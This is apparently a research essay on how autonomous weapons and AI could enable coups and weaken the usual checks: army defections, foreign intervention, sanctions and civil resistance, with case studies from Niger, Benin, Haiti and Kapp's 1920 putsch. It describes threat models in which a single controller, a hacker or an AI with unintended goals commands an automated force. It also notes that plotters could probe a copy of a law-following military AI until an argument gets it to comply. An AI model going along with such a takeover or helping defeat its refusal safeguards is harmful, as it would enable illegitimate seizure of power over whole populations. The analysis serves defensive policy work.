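Forethought lists reasons why the rest of an army might not intervene: fear of bloodshed, threats against key people, political pressure, real or apparent popular support, confusion that lasts until it is too late, and inertia. Most of these could also help a faction with drones. Drones can threaten a general as effectively as soldiers can, and hacked communications would make the confusion worse.

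The effect of fear of bloodshed is less clear. It protects plotters who send human troops into the capital, but it protects robots much less, since shooting down a drone doesn't kill a comrade. A loyal brigade might therefore attack a machine force more readily than a human one, unless it expects the machines to kill many of its own people. Plotters who rely on machines would also find it harder to claim popular support. Jerry Rawlings, who led the Ghanaian coup, had ruled the country before and had a following in the ranks, so other soldiers could easily believe that many of their colleagues supported him.

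### Guards set against the army

Rulers who counterbalance the army often keep presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside its command. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested whether this works, using 16 case studies and data on security forces in many countries over time. De Bruin found that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to fight the plotters rather than by making it harder for the forces to coordinate.

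The two-unit game illustrates this. Suppose South is replaced by a presidential guard whose members expect the plotters to disband it, so that joining a successful coup is worth −1 to the guard instead of 3. If North defends, the guard gets 4 from defending and 0 from joining. If North joins, the guard gets 0 from defending and −1 from joining. Defending is better in both cases, so the guard's choice doesn't depend on what it expects North to do. If North understands the guard's position, it expects the guard to defend and so defends too. The plotters can still seize the radio station and announce that the guard has joined them, but the announcement won't be believable.

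But armies resent these rival forces. Counterbalancing often provokes the coups it is meant to prevent, although it significantly lowers their chance of success, according to Hamilton College's summary of an earlier paper by De Bruin on developing states. Coup attempts are also more likely to turn into civil wars when a country has several security forces, according to the description of De Bruin's book in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). In the game, the coup turns into a civil war if North joins it because it has misjudged the guard.

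Suppose, for illustration, that a country would otherwise have ten coup attempts in a century and that half would succeed. If counterbalancing raises the number of attempts to 15 and lowers the success rate to one in three, the country still has five successful coups, but the number of failed ones rises from five to ten, and some of those could start a war. A reviewer for PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, was unimpressed by counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups and wanted to see how De Bruin's results on coup success changed with different measures of counterbalancing.

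The attempt in Niger in August 2026 involved most of these elements. The mutineers were young soldiers, many of whom had been fighting jihadists and were angry about their losses. They attacked an air base at the capital's airport. *Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt* (2026) reports that they then headed for the presidential palace and the national broadcaster. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026), an Associated Press story, says they outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them and were trying to rally troops outside the city. The guard and other loyal units fought anyway. Afterwards, state television broadcast live footage of dozens of captured or dead mutineers, so any undecided unit could see who had won.

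However, the loyal forces had help from Russia's Africa Corps, which has only 200 to 300 people in Niger. The mutineers held out at the base for hours until the Corps intervened on the ground and from the air. Firepower seems to have mattered a good deal once both sides had decided to fight. Niger's presidential guard also may not make the government safer in the long run. The junta leader it was protecting, Abdourahamane Tchiani, commanded it in 2023, when he used it to overthrow the elected president.

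### Removing the people who can refuse

Members of a human guard unit resist a coup because they would lose their jobs, status or lives if it succeeded. Robots have no such stake, so ten separate robot forces would not check one another if the same person could give orders to all of them. Counterbalancing with robots would require different people to command the forces, each with software that the others cannot control. If these commanders fought each other, their machines would also lack the reluctance to shoot that has kept many coups bloodless. This could make a coup less attractive to attempt but more destructive if someone attempts it.

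Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains more generally what an army loses when machines replace people. Each level of an army's hierarchy turns a broad order into narrower ones, so an order to take an island becomes orders to steer a particular ship, prepare the landing craft and fire at a particular target. This works only if people at each level usually obey, but they also have a little room for their own judgment. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is clearly illegal. Torges calls this room for judgment a safety valve, because it means a bad order from one commander doesn't automatically reach every weapon below.

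Automation can remove the human safeguard in a chain of command one level at a time. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft, so that one pilot directs several machines instead of several other pilots. In a further step, the human moves up a level and gives a lead drone a general instruction, such as to suppress the air defences in an area, and the drone divides the work among a swarm. Torges sees no reason in principle why this should stop before a single person is left at the top, with machines faithfully carrying out orders at every level below. Whoever controlled the top would then control the whole force, and this could be the commander, a foreign hacker, or an AI system with goals that nobody intended.

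The danger starts well before that point. According to Torges, it depends on how few people or systems control enough of the force to be decisive. Suppose an army has 1,000 armed robots and a coup takes 200 of them. If 50 officers command 20 robots each, a plotting officer has to win over nine others. If each approach has a 10% chance of being reported, the plot has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of staying secret, even if all nine eventually agree. If the same 1,000 robots are divided among four officers, with 250 each, any one of them can act without telling anybody.

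Torges doesn't expect militaries to choose on their own to keep people in the chain of command. Machines don't tire or panic, and removing people makes an army faster and better coordinated. If one country does it, its rivals may feel they have to follow.

### Safeguards borrowed from nuclear command

Nuclear weapons already put enormous force in the hands of a few people, and Torges draws on the safeguards that nuclear states have developed.

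Integrity of command means that weapons act only on genuine orders. Each order carries a cryptographic code that proves who sent it, and engineers protect the systems that transmit it. This would stop an outsider from taking over an army of robots with false orders, but not a head of state or general who plans a coup, since their orders are genuine. It could even help them, because nobody else could tell the machines to stop.

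Containment limits how much damage one compromised commander or system can do. No single commander or system should be able to reach too much of the force, and the weapons shouldn't all share the same flaw. In the example above, containment means dividing the robots among 50 officers with 20 each instead of four with 250 each. It works against hackers and ambitious colonels, but much less well against the person at the top, whose job is to command the entire force.

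Soundness of command means that the orders themselves are checked, including those from the top. More than one party might have to agree before the force can act, or subordinates might be able to refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. This safeguard applies most directly to a coup by a country's own leader.

Commanders have good reasons to want integrity and containment, which protect their control from other people. But soundness limits their own control, and usually no one can introduce it unless they agree. In American nuclear command, for example, two officers have to act together to launch a missile, which guards against a rogue officer, but the president can order a nuclear attack without any other official's agreement.

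A commander who isn't planning a coup may still have military reasons to oppose a rule that two people must approve an attack. An enemy could paralyse the army by killing or cutting off one of them, and a few minutes' delay could be disastrous in a war between fast machines. One compromise would be to require a second approval only where speed matters least and the danger of a coup is greatest, for example before armed robots can operate in the country's capital. Forethought recommends that orders to military AI either pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a veto for judges.

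### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Torges's argument depends on the machines that replace soldiers being perfectly obedient, but they don't have to be. Forethought proposes training military AI to follow the law and refuse to take part in coups, even when a leader insists that the order is legal. Such machines could be a stronger check than human soldiers, because they would lack many of the weaknesses that plotters rely on.

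Soldiers in the two-unit game give in because they want to be on the winning side. A machine that defends the lawful government whatever the other units do has no such motive. If South consists of these machines and everyone knows it, *p* is close to 100% and North defends as well, even if the plotters seize every radio station in the country. A small number of reliable machines might therefore make a much larger human army more willing to resist a coup. Machines that everyone knows will support the plotters have the opposite effect. They push *p* towards zero, and North joins the coup even if it hates the plotters.

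Engineers can also test machines in ways that nobody can test soldiers. They could put the same system through thousands of simulated coups, varying the excuses and the people giving the orders, and correct it when it obeys.

Identical machines make the same mistakes, so a legal argument or false news report that persuades one of them will probably persuade them all. A plotter dealing with a hundred human commanders would have to overcome a hundred somewhat different judgments. Using AI from several companies, as Forethought recommends, would bring back some of this variety. Forethought also notes that part of staging a coup today is working out who would support it, and that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably predict which AI systems would go along. The tests that reassure the public could therefore help a plotter who has a copy of the system and can privately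 try out arguments until one works.

Armies may also not want machines that can refuse orders. Suppose a robot force receives 10,000 orders a day and wrongly refuses one in a thousand. That would be 3,650 wrongful refusals a year, some of them during battle. An order to join a coup might come once in fifty years, or never. Almost every refusal commanders saw would therefore be a mistake, and they would reasonably ask for a way to override it. But a commander plotting a coup could use the same override to make the robots take part.

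Narrower rules would help, because a robot that refuses only a short list of orders, such as to surround the legislature or arrest judges, would rarely cause trouble in a foreign war. The override could also belong to someone outside the chain of command, such as a court. Plotters would then need the court's support as well as the army's, or would have to fake the court's authorization.

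## Records of foreign responses to coups

If a country's own forces fail to stop a coup, foreign governments could still try to undo it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson was sceptical that they could rescue a great power, but Wiblin thought they would have unusually strong motives to try, partly because the takeover might be permanent. Governments can wait out an ordinary junta and try to remove it later, but they would have a reason to act at once if they could see that AI would keep a new regime in power forever. Davidson doubted that this would make much difference, because governments mostly think about the next decade or so. He also didn't believe they stay out of ordinary coups because they expect the new rulers to fall eventually.

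### Sanctions and recognition

Outsiders usually respond to a coup by condemning it, suspending the country from regional bodies and imposing sanctions. Much of the evidence comes from Africa, where governments began to develop common rules against coups after the 1997 coup in Sierra Leone, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Unconstitutional Changes of Government* (2016). In July 2000 they adopted the Lomé Declaration, which bans military coups and provides for sanctions against the resulting regimes. The African Union (AU) now enforces these rules.

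Successful coups in Africa became rarer after 1990, but the rate rose again in the 2020s. Souaré (2014), in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état*, counted 88 between 1952 and 2012, with 63 before 1990 (about 1.7 a year), 15 between 1990 and the Lomé Declaration (1.4 a year) and 10 after it (0.8 a year). Souaré attributes the decline partly to the AU's policy. Dersso and Shewadeg (2025), in *Coup d’état continues to surge*, counted eleven coups in nine African states from 2020 to 2025, or about 1.8 a year. The rules were the same, so either they had never had much effect or governments had stopped enforcing them.

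Dersso and Shewadeg blame weak enforcement. When Chad's president died in 2021 and the army installed his son, the African Union (AU) didn't suspend Chad, citing the country's importance in fighting terrorism. In Gabon, the general who led the 2023 coup won about 90% of the vote in an election that AU rules should have barred him from entering. The AU then lifted Gabon's suspension. An officer planning a coup could conclude that the penalty is only a couple of years of strained diplomatic relations.

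Sanctions may not reverse coups that have already happened, even if they deter some others. After the 2020 coup in Mali, the AU and the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, banned trade in goods, stopped financial transactions and closed borders. DIIS's *The “politics of coups” shape the response to West Africa´s military juntas* describes their milder response to Guinea in 2021 and Burkina Faso in 2022, which was limited to suspensions, asset freezes and travel bans. None of the three ousted presidents returned. The harsher sanctions on Mali did lead the junta to appoint a civilian-led interim government, and ECOWAS lifted the sanctions. Eight months later, the colonel behind the 2020 coup arrested the interim president and took over.

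Three countries are too few to settle the question. A larger study, *In-Group We Trust, No More?* (Corda 2026), examined all the sanctions that outsiders imposed on African countries between 1990 and 2021 to promote democracy. Its statistical models account for the fact that governments choose whom to sanction. Sanctions were more likely to succeed when regional organisations took part than when only distant powers such as the United States or the EU imposed them, although the distant powers can do more economic damage. Corda attributes this to rulers feeling more obliged to listen to a group they belong to, and expecting it to lift sanctions promptly once they comply. But regional bodies also accept fairly little as compliance, so a sanction counted as a success may have achieved much less than a return to democracy.

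Sebastian Elischer found that juntas restored civilian government after about half of 32 coups between 1989 and 2017, according to ADF's *coups rarely end with smooth road back to civilian rule* (2023). But Elischer adds that democracies did not emerge even when the soldiers withdrew. Foreign governments may be satisfied with an obedient civilian president while the same officers remain in charge.

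Sanctions may work better by turning insiders against a ruler. Using data from 1972 to 2013, Langer's *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État* found that Western sanctions initially raise the likelihood of a coup in the target country by more than four percentage points, though the effect fades over time. For the period after the Cold War, the estimates are 1.7 points for all coups and 2.1 for successful ones. Successful coups are a subset of all coups, so the difference between the estimates probably shouldn't be taken too literally. Sanctioned countries may also be unstable for other reasons. Still, officers who lose money and foreign contacts could plausibly become more willing to remove the ruler responsible.

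Sanctions can threaten a ruler who needs officers by making those officers poor and angry enough to stage a coup. A faction whose weapons obey it directly would face a weaker threat of a coup from within. It would still need fuel, spare parts and chips, so sanctions could hurt it by cutting off supplies.

The United States would also be unusually hard to sanction. It normally imposes sanctions itself, and much of their force comes from the dollar and American banks. Other countries could refuse to trade with it, but they would lose a large share of their own trade. The African results, though already rather discouraging, may therefore be too optimistic as a guide to an American coup.

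### Five attempts at rescue

Foreign governments sometimes threaten or use force. In four of the five cases below, the faction gave up or lost. The population figures are rough and compare the target country with only the main intervener. For the Gambia, that is Senegal, which led the operation, although Nigeria and others also took part.

| Case | Main intervener | Time from seizure to outcome | Population ratio | Leader to restore or protect | Outcome |
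|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1991–94 | United States | Three years | 35 to 1 | In exile | Leader returned |
| Sierra Leone, 1997–98 | Nigeria | Nine months | 25 to 1 | In exile | Leader returned, civil war continued |
| Gambia, 2016–17 | Senegal | Six weeks | 7 to 1 | Sworn in abroad | Defeated president left |
| Niger, 2023 | Nigeria, which only threatened force | No intervention | 8 to 1 | Captive | Junta stayed |
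| Benin, 2025 | Nigeria | Less than a day | 16 to 1 | Free and in office | Coup failed |

The coup attempt in Benin began before dawn on 7 December 2025. Soldiers attacked the home of the president's military chief of staff, then fought the Republican Guard at President Patrice Talon's residence as they tried to seize him. *Nigerian airstrikes helped foil coup attempt, Benin says* (Dzirutwe, Corey-Boulet and Adjoha, 2025) gives the government's account of what followed. The mutineers took the state television station and held it until loyal troops drove them out. They retreated to their base, where soldiers surrounded them and Nigerian jets attacked. The strikes disabled armoured vehicles without killing anyone.

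Benin asked Nigeria for air support against the coup attempt, and then for ground troops. "Nigeria didn't just go there, Nigeria was invited," a spokesman for Nigeria's president told African Business (*Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention*, 2025). Benin's foreign minister said the base was in a crowded area, so the Nigerian jets had to hit the vehicles there precisely and stop them from getting out. France supplied intelligence, and Benin's president, Patrice Talon, announced the same day that the coup had failed, according to International IDEA's *Benin* (2025).

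According to the government itself, the plotters had already failed to capture the president and had lost the television station before the jets struck their base. Loyal units might have won without help, although the armoured vehicles could have caused much more bloodshed if they had left the base. So Benin is good evidence that outsiders can act within hours, but weaker evidence that they can rescue a government whose forces have given up.

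In the Gambia, President Yahya Jammeh lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave. ECOWAS recognised the winner, Adama Barrow, who was sworn in at the Gambian embassy in Senegal. ECOWAS troops crossed the border the same day, and Jammeh went into exile two days later without a battle. The head of his small army had already made clear that his soldiers would not fight.

Haiti's soldiers also gave in before a battle, but only after three years. They overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in September 1991. Embargoes made a very poor country poorer without bringing him back, and in 1993 the junta abandoned an agreement to let him return. In September 1994 the United States prepared an invasion force of roughly 20,000 against a Haitian army about a third as large. The junta accepted amnesty and exile just as this force was about to enter, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'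 *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a guide for American officials. The guide concludes from past cases that threats succeed only when governments back them with action, often by deploying ground troops.

Sierra Leone was the bloodiest of these cases. Soldiers overthrew President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah in May 1997 and invited a rebel army to join them. Nigerian troops tried to dislodge them in June but failed. A larger Nigerian-led force took the capital in February 1998, and Kabbah returned the next month. But the defeated soldiers and rebels retreated into the countryside, and in January 1999 they fought their way back into the city, killing thousands. The war continued until 2002. Restoring a working state took much longer than returning Kabbah to office, and it required UN and British troops.

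### Why nobody invaded Niger

Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. ECOWAS imposed severe sanctions and threatened force if the junta did not release him within a week, but it did not invade when the deadline passed. Two years later, Nigeria sent jets to Benin within hours of a coup attempt there.

Relative strength doesn't explain very well why West African states intervened in the Gambia but not in Niger. Nigeria has about eight times as many people as Niger, a bigger margin than Senegal had over the Gambia. A war in Niger would have been much harder than the Gambian operation, because Niger is huge and its army had years of combat experience, but Nigeria was still far stronger overall.

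Bazoum's captivity probably mattered more. The plotters could have killed him as soon as an invasion began. He couldn't rally loyal troops, and no part of the army was openly fighting for him. Talon, by contrast, was free and could ask for jets to support soldiers who were already winning. The juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso also said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on them, so Nigeria risked a regional war. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the sanctions and border closure drew public criticism within Niger and that the junta moved closer to Russia. The junta was still in power three years later, when Russian forces helped it defeat the mutiny of August 2026.

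Nigeria also had more to lose in Benin. An analyst told Dzirutwe and colleagues that a hostile government there could have destabilised south-western Nigeria, on which the country's economy relies heavily, and left Nigeria with unfriendly neighbours on several sides. Less than two weeks before the attempt in Benin, soldiers toppled the president of Guinea-Bissau. With about two million people, the country would have been an easy target, but Nigeria only condemned the coup. Dersso and Shewadeg believe the president arranged it himself to avoid losing an election, in which case there was no obvious victim to rescue.

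This supports Wiblin's claim that motives matter, and suggests that a legitimate leader who is alive, free and asking for help may matter as much as a strong neighbour. Speed seems less essential. Nigeria acted within hours in Benin, but Aristide returned to power in Haiti after three years because the junta was no stronger in 1994 than in 1991.

Four of the five attempted foreign rescues worked, but that 80% rate can't be applied to all coups, because governments generally intervene where they expect to win. They stayed out of most of the 245 successful coups that Powell and Thyne count up to 2024. If outsiders had reversed ten of those by force, which is probably a generous guess, the rate would be about 4%. That rate leaves out rapid rescues like the one in Benin, because Powell and Thyne count a coup that ends within seven days as a failure. The 4% rate is probably a better starting point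 than 80%, but it combines countries where a rescue would have been impossible with many where nobody cared enough to try.

### Could anyone rescue the United States or China?

The rescuers in the table had at least seven times the population of the countries they entered. No country has five times as many people as the United States, and all other countries combined have only about three times its economic output. India has only slightly more people than China, and the rest of the world combined has about five times China's output. Forces coming to rescue the United States would also have to cross oceans that the US Navy dominates, or start from Canada or Mexico. Most importantly, a faction that had captured either government might control its nuclear weapons, a danger that no intervener in the table faced.

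After a coup in the United States, foreign governments would at least have somebody to support. US law sets out a long line of succession, and a vice president, a Speaker of the House or the winner of an election could form a government abroad, much as Adama Barrow, the winner of the Gambia's 2016 election, did in Senegal. But a president who used autonomous weapons that obey him to stay in office would already control the country's embassies, bank accounts and UN seat. Other governments would have to decide that he was no longer president, which is harder than continuing to recognise a president whom soldiers have overthrown.

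China has no competitive elections or independent courts that could show outsiders who the rightful leader is. If one part of the Communist Party displaced another, foreign governments would probably deal with whoever won. In the struggle after Mao's death in 1976, security and military leaders backed Hua Guofeng against the Gang of Four, and foreign governments dealt with Hua without trying to change the result.

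Foreign governments may also be slow to decide whether a coup has happened. The United States took 76 days to apply its legal restrictions on aid after the coup in Niger, partly because it was negotiating with the junta and wanted to keep cooperating. Tomohiro Hosoi, who analysed African Union (AU) responses to coups since 2007, found that the AU rarely imposed sanctions when a coup was not purely military. In Zimbabwe in 2017, for example, the army confined Robert Mugabe to his house until he resigned, and the AU accepted the result. An AI-enabled coup by a president or a company's chief executive could look even less like a military coup.

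Such a delay would be especially dangerous after an AI-enabled coup if, as Davidson expects, automated AI research can produce years of progress in a few months. If the coup faction controlled the most advanced AI and had factories to make use of it, it might grow much stronger while a coalition spent 76 days agreeing on a response.

### Stronger motives to intervene, and to give in

Wiblin is probably right that a coup in Washington would alarm other governments more than one in Equatorial Guinea. Megan Shannon reports in *The International Community's Reaction to Coups* that coups against democracies and in wealthy countries attract more foreign reactions, while oil wealth and heavy trade make no difference. The United States is a wealthy democracy, so a coup there should draw a strong reaction. But the reactions Shannon studied are signals such as public condemnation, which require far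 less of a government than sending an army.

The more important a country is, the more other governments need to get along with whoever runs it. NATO took no action over the coups in Greece and Turkey, both members. Its treaty requires members to defend each other against outside attacks, but not against coups. After Egypt's army removed the elected president in 2013, the United States avoided deciding whether this was a coup, because calling it one could have disrupted a valuable security partnership. America's allies would have even more reason to be careful in responding to a coup in the United States, since many rely on it for their defence.

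Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons the year before General Pervez Musharraf overthrew its elected government in October 1999. The Commonwealth suspended the country and the United States restricted aid, but nobody sent troops. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and waived the sanctions, and Musharraf stayed in power until 2008. The comparison is limited because he was not trying to build a permanent regime and Pakistan is not a great power, but foreign governments worked with him despite having good reason to worry about who controlled the country's nuclear weapons.

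Foreign governments were similarly cautious during the 2023 mutiny in Russia, when Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched towards Moscow. The United States told the Kremlin that it was not involved and publicly called the crisis an internal matter. But it had little sympathy for the Russian government, so its restraint doesn't prove that it would have stayed out of a mutiny against a friendly one.

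No small faction with autonomous weapons has ever taken over a nuclear-armed great power, so Wiblin's permanence argument remains untested, though it could turn out to be important. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values preventing permanent American dictatorship at 100, and that joining a coalition would raise the chance of success by two percentage points but bring the government a loss of 5. Joining is worth 2, which is less than the loss, so the government stays out. If it decides that permanence makes the outcome three times as bad as it first judged, joining is worth 6 and it takes part. Fifty governments might all make that calculation, but each would be tempted to let the others take the risk. A threat of nuclear retaliation could also raise the expected loss far above 5.

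Limited foreign help takes far fewer resources than a full rescue and may be a better thing to hope for. While part of the target's army is still resisting, foreign governments can share intelligence, as France did with Benin. They can also recognise the lawful government immediately, give its leaders a safe place from which to broadcast, and tell isolated units that others are fighting. Commanders decide largely by guessing what other commanders will do, so accurate news from abroad could keep them from surrendering to a faction that has captured only the capital. In August 1991 the plotters cut Gorbachev's telephone lines in Crimea, and he followed the failure of their coup on the BBC and other foreign radio stations.

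This kind of help would be useful to a brigade that can still choose sides, but it would do little against autonomous weapons that already take orders from the faction, unless foreign governments could also hack them or block their orders.

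## Studies of civil resistance and military occupation

If neither the army nor foreign governments stop a coup, the population may still undo it. In March 1920 about 5,000 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a little-known official, chancellor. The regular army refused to fight them, and the elected government fled. The government's supporters called a general strike, which up to 12 million workers joined. Kapp gave up after four days, with Berlin's trains, electricity and water cut off, civil servants ignoring his orders, and the central bank refusing to give him money.

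Kapp's coup failed even though the brigade that put him in power never turned against him. A faction with perfectly obedient drones could therefore fail in the same way if it still needed people to run the trains and the central bank.

### How often civil resistance works

The best-known statistics come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all aimed to remove a regime, expel a foreign occupier or gain independence. The study included only organised campaigns with recognisable leaders, which ruled out spontaneous riots. A campaign counted as successful if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. By this standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

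The list probably leaves out many failures, because few people record a movement that the police crush in its first week. If there were 50 such failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns on the list, the nonviolent success rate would drop from 53% to 35%. The list has a similar gap for violent campaigns, since most had to cause at least 1,000 battle deaths to be included. The comparison between the two success rates is therefore more reliable than either rate alone. But it still depends on classifying movements as violent or nonviolent when they often had both armed and peaceful wings. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues warn in *Only a Moment in Time* (2026) that reclassifying even a few campaigns can change the conclusions.

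Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and found almost the same success rates. Among 565 finished campaigns, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. Nonviolent campaigns still did better after allowing for regime type, repression and military strength, so they don't win merely by picking weak opponents.

This research also produced the "3.5% rule", the claim that no government has survived a movement that brought out 3.5% of the population at its peak. In the United States, that would mean about 12 million people at one event. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, says the figure describes past movements and is not necessarily a target for future ones. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached it, and Bahrain's 2011–2014 movement failed even though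 more than 6% of the population took part.

### The decline since 2010

Civil resistance has worked less well recently. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded up to 65% of the time in the 1990s, but less than 34% of the time between 2010 and 2019. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8%. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers can now gather crowds quickly through social media, but they rely too much on marches and too little on strikes, which take more planning and do more economic damage. More than half of the movements also had a violent fringe, up from about a third, which gives governments an excuse for harsh repression.

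Dahl and colleagues tested explanations of this kind against a different dataset and found little support for most of them. Their statistical model estimates how much mass mobilisation raised a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy, and allows that effect to vary between 1900 and 2019. The effect was clear only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s. For most of the twentieth century, mass movements made rulers more likely to fall, usually without democracy following, but this effect also became undetectable around 2010. By their measures, movements were getting larger again after 2010, and neither the movements' social diversity nor the level of physical repression changed at the right times to explain the pattern.

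Dahl and colleagues suspect that the answer lies with the people around the ruler. As the Cold War ended, foreign patrons withdrew support from dictators, and senior officials could hope for a good career in a democracy. Today an autocrat can find other patrons and can probably watch and reward potential defectors more effectively. Dahl and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but haven't tested it rigorously.

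An effect too small to detect may still exist, and these data stop in 2019. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) reports that protesters have since driven out leaders in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar. But in Tanzania a crackdown after the 2025 election killed more than a thousand people, and the government survived. The recent success rate of about a third is probably the right starting point for estimating a population's chances against a future faction. Rulers have brought the rate down to that level while still relying on human soldiers.

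### Why rulers give in

A peaceful crowd can't physically remove a ruler who has an army. It has to work through the people on whom the ruler depends.

The process starts with mass participation, which is easier for a peaceful movement because it doesn't ask its members to kill anyone or live in the jungle. Many of those members then stop working, buying or paying taxes, so the government loses revenue and services. In February 2020, for example, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike and forced the government to close all but three border checkpoints. Business owners and officials who are losing money begin to press for concessions, as many white business owners did in South Africa under apartheid. If the ruler decides to end the protests by force, soldiers and police have to choose whether to obey, and in Serbia in 2000 they refused to shoot.

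Shooting protesters can also weaken a ruler. In Bangladesh, the government killed hundreds of people in July 2024, which brought even more people onto the streets. Reuters reported that the army then refused to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country in August.

Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that large-scale defections by the security forces made a nonviolent campaign 46 times likelier to succeed. This figure is closer to a ratio of odds than of probabilities, since 46 times a 3% chance would be 138%. If a campaign had one chance of success for every three of failure, or 25%, defections would raise this to 46 for every three, or about 94%. But the estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, and it doesn't account for whether the defections came before or after the campaign began to succeed. Singh found in his study of coups that soldiers like to join the winning side,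 so some of them surely defected because the movement was already winning.

Security forces defected in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In many of the revolutions of 1989, for example, civilians and officials changed sides while the security forces did not. But even without defections, some rulers must have given in when they realised that their soldiers might refuse orders, which a ruler with reliable machines would not have to fear. The share of these campaigns that could have succeeded against an army of robots is therefore smaller than the nearly half that succeeded without defections.

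### Replacing the soldiers and the strikers

Davidson argues that a faction could use machines to replace both the soldiers who might refuse to shoot and the workers who might go on strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about governments in general. It points out that security forces restrain a government in two ways. They can refuse orders, and the government has to avoid harming the part of the population it recruits them from, or they may overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Automation would weaken both restraints.

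Kulveit and colleagues also argue that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers and taxpayers. They compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can neglect its taxpayers and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution favoured democracy because countries benefited from an educated and free population, and that AI might remove that benefit.

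No one has tested these arguments on a fully automated state, but Bahrain comes fairly close to testing the part about soldiers. The monarchy had recruited many of its soldiers and police abroad, and in March 2011 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more than a thousand others. Few of these men had relatives or neighbours among the protesters, and the security forces held together. The country also had oil revenue and a rich neighbouring ally. So the known exception to the 3.5% rule is a country whose ruler depended unusually little on the protesters. This is only one case, but it is what one would expect from Davidson's argument.

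The East Timorese faced a similar problem after Indonesia invaded in 1975. By 1980 the Indonesian army had destroyed most of the armed resistance, and nearly a third of the population had died. Stephan and Chenoweth write that the movement later turned to nonviolent protest, much of it where it could reach people with influence over the Indonesian government. Timorese students worked with the Indonesian opposition and climbed over embassy fences in Jakarta to hold sit-ins. In 1991 soldiers killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession in Dili, the territory's capital, and a British film-maker recorded the killings. The next year the US Congress cut off funding for training Indonesia's military. But East Timor got its referendum only in 1999, after Indonesians had overthrown their dictator, Suharto.

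This indirect route might also work against robots, because people who can't persuade a machine may be able to persuade its owner's suppliers, bankers or foreign allies. But it took the East Timorese more than ten years, and it worked because Indonesia depended on outsiders. A faction that had captured the United States would depend on outsiders much less.

### What an automated army would still need

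Autonomous weapons can shoot strikers, but they can't do the strikers' work. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American economic output goes to pay for labour, a share that has barely changed in a century. A faction that automated only the army would be in roughly the position Kapp was in during the 1920 general strike, with loyal forces but without the workers needed to run the country.

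The army would also depend on the economy. Drones need batteries or fuel, ammunition, replacement parts and communications. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air around the clock took about 168 people. Many of them flew the aircraft or studied its video, work that software could do, but others repaired, fuelled and armed it. Small battery-powered drones need far less attention, but someone still has to run the power stations and build replacements.

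Strikes might remain effective until automation is nearly complete. If machines could do 95% of the work in every power station, port and factory, but nothing could run without the other 5%, the people doing that 5% could still halt the economy.

But such a small group would be much easier to control than an entire workforce. Paying a million essential technicians $500,000 a year each would cost $500 billion, less than 2% of American output. The faction could also watch them closely and threaten their families. Automation could therefore weaken strikes well before it makes human workers unnecessary, by reducing the number of people whose cooperation the faction needs.

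The faction may also be able to outlast a general strike, which cuts off the strikers' own wages and food. Soldiers normally suffer too because their families live in the same towns, but machines have no families. A faction with six months of fuel and spare parts might be able to wait until people went back to work, whereas Kapp could not last a week.

### Whether conquest pays

Research on foreign occupation only partly supports the argument, sometimes made by sceptics, that a faction would gain little from ruling a hostile or ruined country. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman argued that a ruthless conqueror can profit from a modern industrial society, because its people produce far more than they need to survive and most of them keep working for the wages they need. Nazi Germany took roughly a third of France's output during much of the occupation, with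 the help of French officials and police.

Germany lost control of the Ruhr, its main coal-mining region, in 1923 despite civil resistance. French and Belgian troops occupied it in January to collect unpaid reparations. German miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and their government printed money to support them, which made an already serious inflation catastrophic. The government called off the resistance in September. The occupiers had brought in their own people to run some of the railways, and they obtained the coal after the resistance ended. The workers lost largely because their side ran out of money first.

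Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, has argued that conquest has become less profitable since then. The value of an advanced economy now lies largely in skilled people, who can emigrate or do their jobs badly, and in supply chains that cross many borders. An army that captured a chip factory, for instance, would still need machines, chemicals and software from abroad.

AI would undo some of this change. If most of a country's income came from data centres, power plants and automated factories, a faction could collect it without the goodwill of millions of skilled workers. In that respect, an automated economy is more like an oilfield than a modern city. Like an oilfield, it would also be vulnerable, because a few people could do enormous damage to a small number of sites. A faction that used bombing to take power might destroy the assets that would have made it independent of the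 population.

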